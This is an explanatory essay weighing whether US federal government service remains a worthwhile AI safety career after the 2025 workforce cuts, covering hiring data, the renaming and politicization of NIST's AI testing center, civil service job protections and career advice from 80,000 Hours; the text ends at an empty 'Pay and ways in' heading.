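# Whether US government service is still a good AI safety career after the 2025 cuts

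## What changed in federal AI work from 2025

AI safety work in the US federal government addresses the dangers of advanced AI. It includes testing models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, writing technical standards, licensing exports of the chips used to train models, and advising the officials who set policy. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut the civilian workforce by about a tenth, froze most hiring and removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. People in this field or planning to enter it had to ask whether the career was still worthwhile, but in 2026 the same administration turned back toward testing AI models and began recruiting young technical staff.

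### Who does the work, and on what terms

Small teams across the executive branch (the White House and the federal departments and agencies) share federal AI work. The team with the clearest responsibility for safety began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) describes NIST as making recommendations and doing the technical work to carry out what others in the administration have decided. NIST does not choose national priorities. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export licenses for advanced chips.

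Most of the staff are career civil servants, hired to serve under any administration and formally without regard to party. The administration chooses the political appointees above them, who normally leave when it does. Probationary employees are those an agency has recently hired or promoted, usually within the past year or two, and it can dismiss them more easily than colleagues with full protection. They make up most of any new office, and the US AI Safety Institute was barely a year old when the cuts began.

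The administration has also been working to make the first two groups less distinct. A January 2025 order created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that involve policy. People in those posts lose the usual protections against dismissal and can be fired for failing to "faithfully implement administration policies". Baehler (2026), a critic of the change, reports in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, expected to move about 50,000 posts into the category. No posts had yet been moved when OPM issued the final rules in February 2026.

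### The size of the cuts

The federal government had 348,219 departures and 116,912 hires in 2025, according to *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026). Departures were up 80.8% on 2024 and hires were down 55.6%. Headcount fell 10.3%, from 2,312,301 to 2,074,649, and the Commerce Department lost 13.8% of its staff. The most often quoted figures for 2025, 322,000 departures and 102,000 hires, leave out December. They come from data that OPM released on January 8, 2026, which Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Cuts Shrink Federal Workforce Across Nearly All Agencies* (2026).

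Most of the reduction in the federal workforce happened by the end of 2025. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, with data to September 2026, reports a net loss of 258,108 employees since January 20, 2025. Anyone checking these numbers now may find gaps because OPM has closed public access to two dashboards while it reviews their data (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

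Relatively few of those who left had been fired. OPM classed 24,000 of the 322,000 departures in the earlier count as involuntary (17,000 layoffs and 7,000 dismissals of probationary staff), though Baehler notes that other sources put the probationary dismissals alone at 25,000. By OPM's count, 141,084 people took the deferred resignation program, which let them stop work and draw full pay until the end of September 2025, or the end of December if they could retire. These departures count as voluntary, but many who took the offer told reporters they had been pressured, including by threats of layoffs or relocation if they stayed.

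Agencies also took back some of the people they had fired. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) lists 25,747 cases, drawn from news reports and press releases, in which the administration fired someone and then reversed the decision. Courts ordered about half of these reversals.

The change that may matter most to newcomers is in the share of federal workers with less than two years' experience, which fell from 16.2% to 10.3% in a single year, by DeSilver's count. Dismissals explain part of the drop. The lack of hiring explains the rest, since people kept passing the two-year mark and few new workers joined.

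### The hiring freeze

Trump froze federal hiring on his first day back in office. The following month, he ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. The administration extended the freeze twice for fixed periods, then extended it with no end date in Executive Order 14356 of October 15, 2025.

According to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes*, that order also requires each agency to set up a Strategic Hiring Committee of political appointees, including the deputy head and the chief of staff. The committee must approve every vacancy before the agency can create or fill it, and checks that the hire fits the agency's needs and the administration's priorities. Each agency also sends a yearly staffing plan to OPM and the White House budget office. The order exempts political appointees and posts in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Ron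 Sanders, a former federal personnel official, saw potential for politicization in the order but thought most of it described workforce planning that agencies should have been doing anyway.

The administration announced that it had beaten its four-to-one target, and California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015* quotes a figure of roughly 68,000 hires in support of that claim. In the full-year data, the ratio was closer to three to one. Job advertisements were a poor guide to actual hiring. Agencies posted more than 73,000 openings between the inauguration and mid-November 2025, but Brookings found that they had selected a candidate for only about 14,400.

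Hiring picked up in 2026, though unevenly. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, Haddad (2026) counted about 76,000 permanent hires in OPM's monthly files from January to August, compared with the usual 112,000. She expects late records to raise the total to about 82,000, still about a quarter below normal. The pace rose from about 7,000 a month in the first four months to between 11,000 and 13,000 from May. Of the two dozen agencies that do most federal hiring, only the Justice Department and NASA had reached their usual level, and nearly half were hiring at less than half of theirs. The government-wide average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular office can hire.

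The administration now says it wants technical and early-career people. In December 2025 it launched the U.S. Tech Force, which is to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two-year terms. OPM director Scott Kupor told Rogelberg (2026, *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year*) that the government lacks the skills to modernize and that he wants people who know modern software, data science and AI. However, the Tech Force builds AI infrastructure inside agencies, which is different work from testing models for danger. It also launched after the 2025 cuts gutted two earlier technology programs, the U.S. Digital Corps and 18F.

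In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). It is uncertain whether enough young people will come. By November Kupor and the transportation secretary were at Texas Christian University urging students to consider federal careers, but the campaign was getting a cool response (Newhouse 2026, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*). The push also doesn't mean that agencies are refilling the old posts, since around 85% of the people who left by deferred resignation had no replacement by August. OPM cited that figure with approval when it disputed the analysis described in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred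 resignation programs* (Newhouse 2026).

### What happened at NIST

Much of the alarm about federal AI safety work dates from a few days in February 2025 and concerned firings that had not yet happened. On February 19, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire as many as 500 probationary employees. Managers had already told some of them they would be fired, but officials had not settled the final number.

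Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, estimated that NIST had about 3,400 staff and thought the planned dismissals might end the US AI Safety Institute, where most staff were still on probation. Nobody outside the administration knew whether it objected to the institute's work or was simply dismissing the people who were easiest to dismiss, a question Axios raised at the time.

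NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about a seventh of the number forecast. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) both give that figure and report that 42 of the 73 worked on the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. The other 31 came from the rest of NIST. Neither outlet gave a separate count for the US AI Safety Institute, so it lost at most 31 people that day, and possibly far fewer. Axios also reported that the 73 included no technical staff, which would mean that the people who tested models kept their jobs.

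Some of the 73 then got an offer to return. In mid-March a federal judge in Maryland ordered several agencies, including NIST, to offer fired probationary staff their jobs back, at first only until March 27. *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, noted that some agencies were putting rehired staff straight onto paid leave. A court eventually ruled the mass probationary firings illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of those affected.

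NIST nevertheless shrank by 17% in 2025, when more than 700 people left, according to OPM data reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 of them took deferred resignation, and the data show no formal layoffs. Apart from those 80 and the 73 people dismissed, about 550 others left. Most of them presumably resigned, retired or reached the end of a fixed term, though the totals don't show how many would have stayed in a calmer year. Because hiring was frozen, almost nobody replaced the people who left.

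The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on February 5, two weeks before the reports of mass firings. She had spent her year there setting up the institute's first testing work. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that the results included agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

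On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and a new mission. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," but the mission changed less than that language suggests.

CAISI remained inside NIST and still evaluates AI systems, writes guidance and makes voluntary agreements with developers, but it now tests for a narrower set of risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the phrase "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Those three were always among the main concerns about catastrophic misuse. But a body that confines itself to demonstrable risks has less reason to study dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future system escaping its operators' control, which is the main worry for some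 people who would want to work there.

The announcement dropped the word "safety" and the old emphasis on reducing risk in general. Kelly's 2024 plans had also included watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, and work with allied governments so that companies would face similar conditions abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that CAISI's international role is instead to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

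CAISI also had two new tasks. It was to look for foreign influence operations that work through adversaries' AI systems, and to act as industry's main point of contact in government for research on what NIST (2025) calls "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI. Because of the second task, part of the job would now be to serve the industry, even for someone who joined to restrain it.

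Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had protested against the planned firings but responded more mildly to the change. Its release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a description of the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to drop "safety" from the name, so the idea did not start with Lutnick.

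### Policy in both directions

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though the US AI Safety Institute remained in place. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." The Department of Homeland Security closed its AI safety advisory board in March.

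The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* that July, most of which concerns removing regulation and building data centers. In it, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it also assigned CAISI to evaluate the most capable AI models for national security risks and called on agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. The low point for federal safety work therefore came in the first half of 2025, before the plan. In December, the White House issued an order against state AI laws.

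The larger change came in mid-2026, when Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and gave the government early access to those with advanced cyber abilities. He had pulled the order at the last minute a week earlier. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, revived it together with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. David Sacks had led the effort to stop it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Action Plan, called the order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. He also thought it was a mistake, because it could grow into a licensing system for AI models, and he objected that the testing details were classified.

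On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's official term for any kind of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). CAISI was renamed again that autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In October, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

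None of this has the force of a statute, and a president can revoke an executive order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. But under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

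## Whether to enter or stay: the advice and the arguments

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers aimed at the world's most pressing problems, kept recommending careers in US AI policy after the cuts but became more cautious about where in government to start. Former officials and writers on both sides of politics disagree about how much one employee can do under an administration that may not want their advice.

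### How the advice from 80,000 Hours changed

Even before the cuts, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) called government AI work high-risk and high-reward, with a significant chance of little social impact. It recommended the path partly because the government lacked AI skills and was "somewhat keen to hire." The 2025 hiring freeze weakened the second reason.

Early that year, a federal employee with almost four years in AI governance asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay. The employee had no leadership role, had doubted the value of the job even before the turmoil, and was thinking of moving to the Department of Agriculture. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying "could be worth it." Few federal staff understood AI and its risks, and the shortage might get worse, so the adviser thought the employee probably had a lot to contribute even without a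 senior title. The adviser saw little reason to think Agriculture would be more stable. If the job became unsustainable, the adviser considered nonprofits and think tanks a reasonable fallback, though other departing federal workers might be competing for the same openings.

The adviser also expected the government to stabilize gradually. It did, but anyone who stayed for that reason had a long wait, since hiring did not pick up until 2026.

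80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, covers where in US policy to work. It advises people early in their careers to put career capital first, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help them in later jobs. The first job need not involve AI. An intern in Congress who spends much of the day answering phones may still gain more than someone in an AI post that offers fewer contacts. The guide advises people to move later to an institution with power over the risks that worry them most. It names the White House and the Commerce and Defense departments as promising, alongside Congress, large states and some think tanks. For people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, it suggests short degrees, fellowships or congressional jobs.

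80,000 Hours' February 2026 post, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, is less gloomy than its title. It condenses the November guide for newsletter readers and does not discuss the cuts. It states more directly than the guide that technical expertise matters more in federal agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs.

The nonprofit's 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, still recommends the path and says it may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. But it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. The exceptions are people with a lot of relevant career capital from outside government and civil servants who are already fairly senior.

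Slow promotion was a problem long before the 2025 cuts, so this advice would hold without them. The review also says that relatively junior staff can make a big difference, because decision makers defer to experts who work for them. The two claims are compatible if the junior person arrives with expertise, but someone who has to acquire it on the job may wait years before anyone defers to them.

The 2026 review differs from the November guide in two other ways. The guide listed Defense among the promising departments, but the review says there is significant potential for harm there and notes that 80,000 Hours has recommended few jobs in it. The guide also said a PhD was rarely worth the time for a policy career, except for certain executive branch jobs. The review lists PhDs in relevant fields among the degrees that let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. A PhD can take six years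 or more, so it is a poor way to avoid slow promotion for anyone who expects the big decisions soon.

### Power and scarce expertise

The argument for federal work starts with the US government's jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours expects the government to be the most consequential AI regulator in the world.

A president can also abandon or misuse that power. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic for refusing to remove guardrails on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It argues that AI policy relies too heavily on the executive branch and that Congress should build technical expertise elsewhere. One option is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. But this argument is about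 how to write laws, and new institutions would take time to build. Until then, much of the government's capacity to test models and control chips remains in the executive branch, which still needs people to do that work.

The shortage of expertise in government is the least disputed part of the case. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government was trying to catch up. Conservatives have made similar arguments. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the federal government should have a robust capacity to test whether frontier models could help malicious actors cause catastrophes. The American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, warned in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that every delay makes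 this capacity more costly to build. The shortage persisted in October 2026, when the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately.

But expertise helps only if policymakers listen. In February 2025, Axios noted that the staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to the Paris summit where Vance spoke. A reader commenting on *The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 essay about preparing the government for advanced AI, objected that a lack of willingness, not competence, was holding up good regulation. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argued that having independent experts talk to leaders had worked early on because few politicians had heard the case, but that the time for this approach was over now that they knew about AI.

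In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also genuinely serve goals the government already has. One example is monitoring what AI models can do, which also helps with national security and with spotting technology trends. CAISI's work fits that description, which may be part of why it survived. The November guide describes CAISI as testing for loss-of-control scenarios as well as misuse, so its narrower official mission had not ruled out that work.

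The objection was strongest in early 2025. Around the 2024 election, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. His claim looked wrong for a year but has seemed more plausible since the administration embraced frontier testing. Even so, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* found in June 2026 that "the immaturity of the federal government's approach to AI" was obvious. More officials now want advice about AI risk, especially cyberattacks, but they do not yet have a settled process for using it.

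### Timing and seniority

A policy window is a short period, often after a crisis, in which a stalled policy can pass. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the September 11 attacks, too soon for anyone to train for the debate. When COVID-19 hit, long-time biosecurity specialists became sought-after advisers almost overnight. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should build expertise and contacts before an issue becomes urgent.

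People who left government in 2025 missed a chance to work on federal AI policy from inside the following year. That May, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reported that the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had criticized. Being inside also matters more when the work is secret, because outside experts cannot correct a test they are not allowed to see. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential.

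The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for taking a junior post, because senior officials rescued the testing order. Career staff may have shaped the details, but they did not make the decision.

Reaching a position of influence can take most of a career. In 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers. The nonprofit called its model very simplistic, since it assumed that only Washington employees could reach that level, and guessed that its own readers would do better. Travis Hoppe rose from postdoctoral researcher at the National Institutes of Health to first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over 15 years in federal service, according to GovCIO's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

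If the important decisions about AI come in the next few years, a graduate who starts at the bottom now will probably be too junior to affect them. The November guide says some career capital is still worth building unless a person is highly confident that human-level AI will arrive by about 2027. It adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy. That is more encouraging for someone who can enter Congress or win a fellowship than for someone on the standard agency career ladder.

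Ball got there much faster. He joined the White House with a background mostly in state and local policy, led the drafting of the AI Action Plan and left after four months. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast with Frazier and Rozenshtein, he said that anyone called to serve "should probably find a way to say yes," because few people are in the room and a person who knows a subject well may be the best-placed expert on it. He limited his remarks to the White House, and he had been asked to join, which most applicants are not.

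### Carrying out the policy

80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas, and cites the opioid crisis as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly dealt with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because the threat had shifted to illegal fentanyl. AI could change at least as quickly, so an AI law will need officials who understand the technology and can adapt the rules.

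*Best practices already exist*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the training program ML4Good, disputes this priority, arguing that the field already knows many good practices but badly neglects the advocacy that persuades governments to adopt them. This is a reason for more people to do advocacy, but implementation still matters. Once the administration decided to test frontier models, somebody had to design the tests. Ball's reasons for leaving also suggest that implementation is hard to staff. He thought he could write the Action Plan extremely well but would do only a "b plus" job of putting it into practice.

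The harder problem is that federal staff must implement whatever policy the president chooses. Ball said that a White House employee represents the president, and that an expert who quietly departs from the president's wishes because they know more about the subject has misunderstood the job. The November guide likewise notes that all White House staff are expected to advance the administration's policies regardless of their own views. Schedule Policy/Career, the new job category with weaker protection against dismissal, could put similar pressure on career staff in agencies.

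Anyone who plans to join in order to resist from within should therefore reconsider. Civil servants can still influence policy by giving honest advice before a decision and pointing out mistakes early. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours for its 2019 article that they rarely made remarkably good things happen and more often did good by stopping policies that would have accidentally caused harm, though the nonprofit had not checked their stories. The Blog of the APA's *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (2025), which draws on civil servants' reports during Trump's first term, adds that workplace hierarchies limit how far they can act on their ethical judgments.

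### Complicity and false reassurance

Some people object to serving this administration at all, whatever it does about AI. In Lawfare's *Never Means Never*, a part-time Justice Department appointee refused to continue under Trump because that would mean willingly associating with an authoritarian. The writer did not hold ordinary civil servants to the same standard, since they have regular jobs and do not serve at the president's pleasure. That distinction is awkward for AI policy because 80,000 Hours considers political appointments more influential than civil service jobs, and those appointments tie a person more closely to the president.

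Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, writes about officials who find their government morally abhorrent. Staying may be their only chance to make its policies less harmful, but it may also get them used to wrongdoing, and seeing them stay may have the same effect on their colleagues. Luban thinks people with a job offer face a parallel dilemma and should ask whether they are fooling themselves about the good they would do.

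Sigal Samuel, an advice columnist at Vox, answered a federal policy employee with this worry in *I'm doing good work in my government job. Should I quit anyway?* (2025). She suggested that staying is easier to justify if the employee works far from the administration's most controversial actions or can argue for better policies at critical moments. She also pointed out that government employees in a democracy are supposed to heed an elected president even when they disagree. By her first test, a scientist who evaluates models at NIST has a stronger case for staying than someone who works on autonomous weapons.

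Officials had the same argument in Trump's first term. John Bellinger, a State Department legal adviser under George W. Bush, urged civil servants to keep serving. A former Foreign Service officer replied in Princeton Alumni Weekly that the administration did not seem to value expertise, so leaving might be the better way to serve. Much of their disagreement was about whether leaders listened to civil servants, which varies from one office to another.

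False reassurance is a problem more specific to AI safety. The 2026 review warns that an official's work can make it seem that the government is managing the risks when it isn't. This is a serious concern at CAISI, which in late 2026 has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The public may be reassured that the government tests AI models without being able to see how hard the tests are or what happened when a model failed.

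One reply is that CAISI would exist and reassure people whether or not any particular person worked there. If competent staff stay away, the tests get worse and the public may not notice. But a well-known safety researcher lends the program credibility that an unknown engineer does not, so the two cases should not be treated alike.

### Three different decisions

New graduates have the weakest case for going straight into an agency. The 2026 review suggests internships, fellowships, campaigns or a junior think tank job instead. Its advice against low-level posts is general, though, and a graduate with strong technical skills could reasonably take one on a team that tests models or controls chip exports, because the experience would be useful elsewhere even without a promotion. Graduates should also be careful about early political donations, which can close off jobs with the other party.

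The case is much stronger for a mid-career specialist who can enter at a level where people will ask their opinion. Ball advises having well-developed policy ideas before starting, because White House staff sometimes have only 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question. Federal service is unlikely to transform such a person's career. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Senior officials can find work in industry afterward, but these moves attract criticism. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has counted 98 former senior Biden staff who went to companies in the AI industry.

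A serving official already has the access and knowledge that the other two would have to acquire. Leaving also harms the government more than usual now, because agencies have not refilled most of the posts that deferred resignation emptied. The familiar argument for staying is that a worse person might take the job, but this job may stay empty too. The risk of an empty post is a reason to stay only if the work is useful. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) suggests asking whether the job involves doing wrong, what the official could actually "block, document, or escalate," and whether the situation is likely to improve soon. It also recommends setting firm limits before making exceptions becomes a habit. War on the Rocks' *A Moral Guide to Serving in the Trump Administration*, written for the first term, advises officials to revisit the decision week after week as policies change.

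## How to check a particular federal post

Two federal AI jobs in the same department can carry very different risks. An applicant can find out much of what matters before accepting: how easily the agency could end the job, whether the office has secure funding and a basis in law, who reads the office's work, how exposed it is to politics, and what the job pays. CAISI is a good office to try these checks on because its work is the closest in government to AI safety and much about it changed in 2026.

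### Job protection

Until 2025, an agency could remove a probationary employee only over performance or conduct, and anyone who completed the period kept the job automatically. Under an executive order of April 24, 2025, the job now ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person advances the public interest, and the employee has to make that case, according to *Executive Order on “Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service”*, a summary by the left-leaning think tank EPI.

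CAISI has applied the rule in its own recruiting. Its notice for a technical post on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, warns of a possible one-year trial period, after which employment ends unless there is written certification. The agency may consider performance, conduct, its own needs and goals, and the efficiency of the federal service. Someone could therefore do good work and still lose the job because priorities had changed or because nobody signed the certificate. Applicants should ask who signs it, how many recent recruits have received one, and how long the first appointment lasts, since the notice says only that the appointment can be extended up to four years. The post is outside the union bargaining unit.

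For policy staff, the bigger concern is Schedule Policy/Career. On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order moving the first posts into that category. Bednar counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix (*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). About 8,000 people held them, far fewer than the 50,000 first expected. OPM's director said 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

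People in these posts can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases (McKenzie 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). Under the final rule, published on GovInfo, agencies can also dismiss them without the formal steps otherwise required. OPM says the rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination, and that agencies cannot use the category for mass layoffs. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, says staff will be afraid to report waste or mismanagement. Without an outside appeal, employees have to rely much more on their agency to respect OPM's limits.

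The appendix in the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) is detailed enough to check a single job. At NIST it lists only senior and supervisory policy advisors, under four position numbers. It lists no NIST engineers or research scientists, so CAISI's model testers were outside the first transfer. The list for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, is much longer and includes export policy analysts, senior analysts and their supervisors. Someone who wants to work on chip controls is therefore more likely to end up in an unprotected post than someone who wants to test models.

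The same order exempts Schedule Policy/Career posts from trial periods. Older guidance can mislead on this point. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* described the February rule as requiring trial periods. The exemption does little for a new policy analyst, who avoids the certification deadline but never gains the protection that normally follows certification.

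Applicants should ask for the position description number and look it up because, as Bednar points out, a listed title does not cover everyone in the agency who holds it. Agencies had seven days to notify the people affected. OPM also told agencies to record the change on form SF-50, the standard notice of a personnel action, so current staff can check their own files.

A post that is not on the June list may still be added to a later one. Bednar thinks the administration began with senior staff to improve its chances in court and will expand the category if it wins. By August, agencies were advertising some jobs as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for conversion to it (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). That month, the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify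 employees as at-will workers*).

The courts have not settled the matter. Opponents were still filing briefs against the rule in late October 2026, including Justice Connection's *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (2026). That month Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled against "Article II" firings, in which the administration relies on the president's constitutional powers to override civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). Rulings like this help, but slowly. In August 2026, a year and a half after the mass probationary firings, the government was asking an appeals court to reverse the finding that they were wrongful, arguing that the 25,000 workers were "simply out of luck" (Law360, *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*). It would therefore be unwise to accept a post on the assumption that a lawsuit would restore it in time to matter.

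### Money and legal basis

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to a November 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. That would pay about 50 people at the top salary in CAISI's December 2025 job notice, with nothing left for benefits or computing. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the computing needed to evaluate existing models costs millions of dollars a year. A candidate for a testing job should ask what computing budget the team has, since even a skilled evaluator can do little without one.

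No statute establishes CAISI. The Commerce Department created it at President Biden's direction, which is why Lutnick could rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood call for Congress to authorize and properly fund it, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. They wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, so support for a permanent CAISI extends beyond the administration's critics. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wanted "safety" removed from the name, has also called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, MeriTalk reports.

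A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close CAISI or give its work to another office. That deserves some weight for an applicant who hopes to stay for more than one administration. A statute would protect the staff less, since NIST itself has one and still shrank sharply in 2025.

### Whether the work reaches anyone

In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In November two former officials told AP that CAISI had been reporting informally to the White House. Officially, CAISI still reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

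In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

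Critics told AP that political officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A team that briefs the national cyber director before a model's release may have more effect than one that posts a report afterward, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened its conclusions. AP did not report a case of altered findings, but the loss of public reports has already happened.

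Losing the chance to publish matters more on some teams than on others. The Frontier Assessment team writes briefings and memos for officials, so its work can still reach its main readers. The Applied Systems team studies how AI performs in ordinary use, and its December 2025 job notice offered "research papers for publication." A scientist who joined that team to publish would lose more. Unpublished work is also harder to show to a later employer.

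A candidate can ask a prospective manager who received the team's last few evaluations, whether any of them changed a decision, and whether staff may still publish their methods. The rules on speaking about the work may also tighten. McKenzie reports that in the spring of 2026 the administration laid out plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information.

### Political exposure

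In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. By then the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in their dispute over military use of its models.

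The Commerce Department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an official who said the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but had decided to move in a different direction. In this account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. The two versions differ on whether he had started the job, but they don't conflict on the motive because the department gave none.

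His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and NIST director Arvind Raman was filling in.

This is much stronger evidence about the director's job than about an engineer's. Neither departure shows that the administration screens ordinary technical staff for past employers, and CAISI needs people with experience at AI companies. But frequent changes of director affect everyone, because each new director can reorder projects and may decide who is certified to stay after their trial period. Anyone who has worked at Anthropic or taken a public position on AI regulation should ask the hiring manager whether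 that could cause trouble.

The technical staff notice requires new hires to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Salvador and colleagues say that AI specialists are often reluctant to join because they would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. It therefore makes sense to get an ethics ruling before resigning from a current job.

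### Pay and ways in

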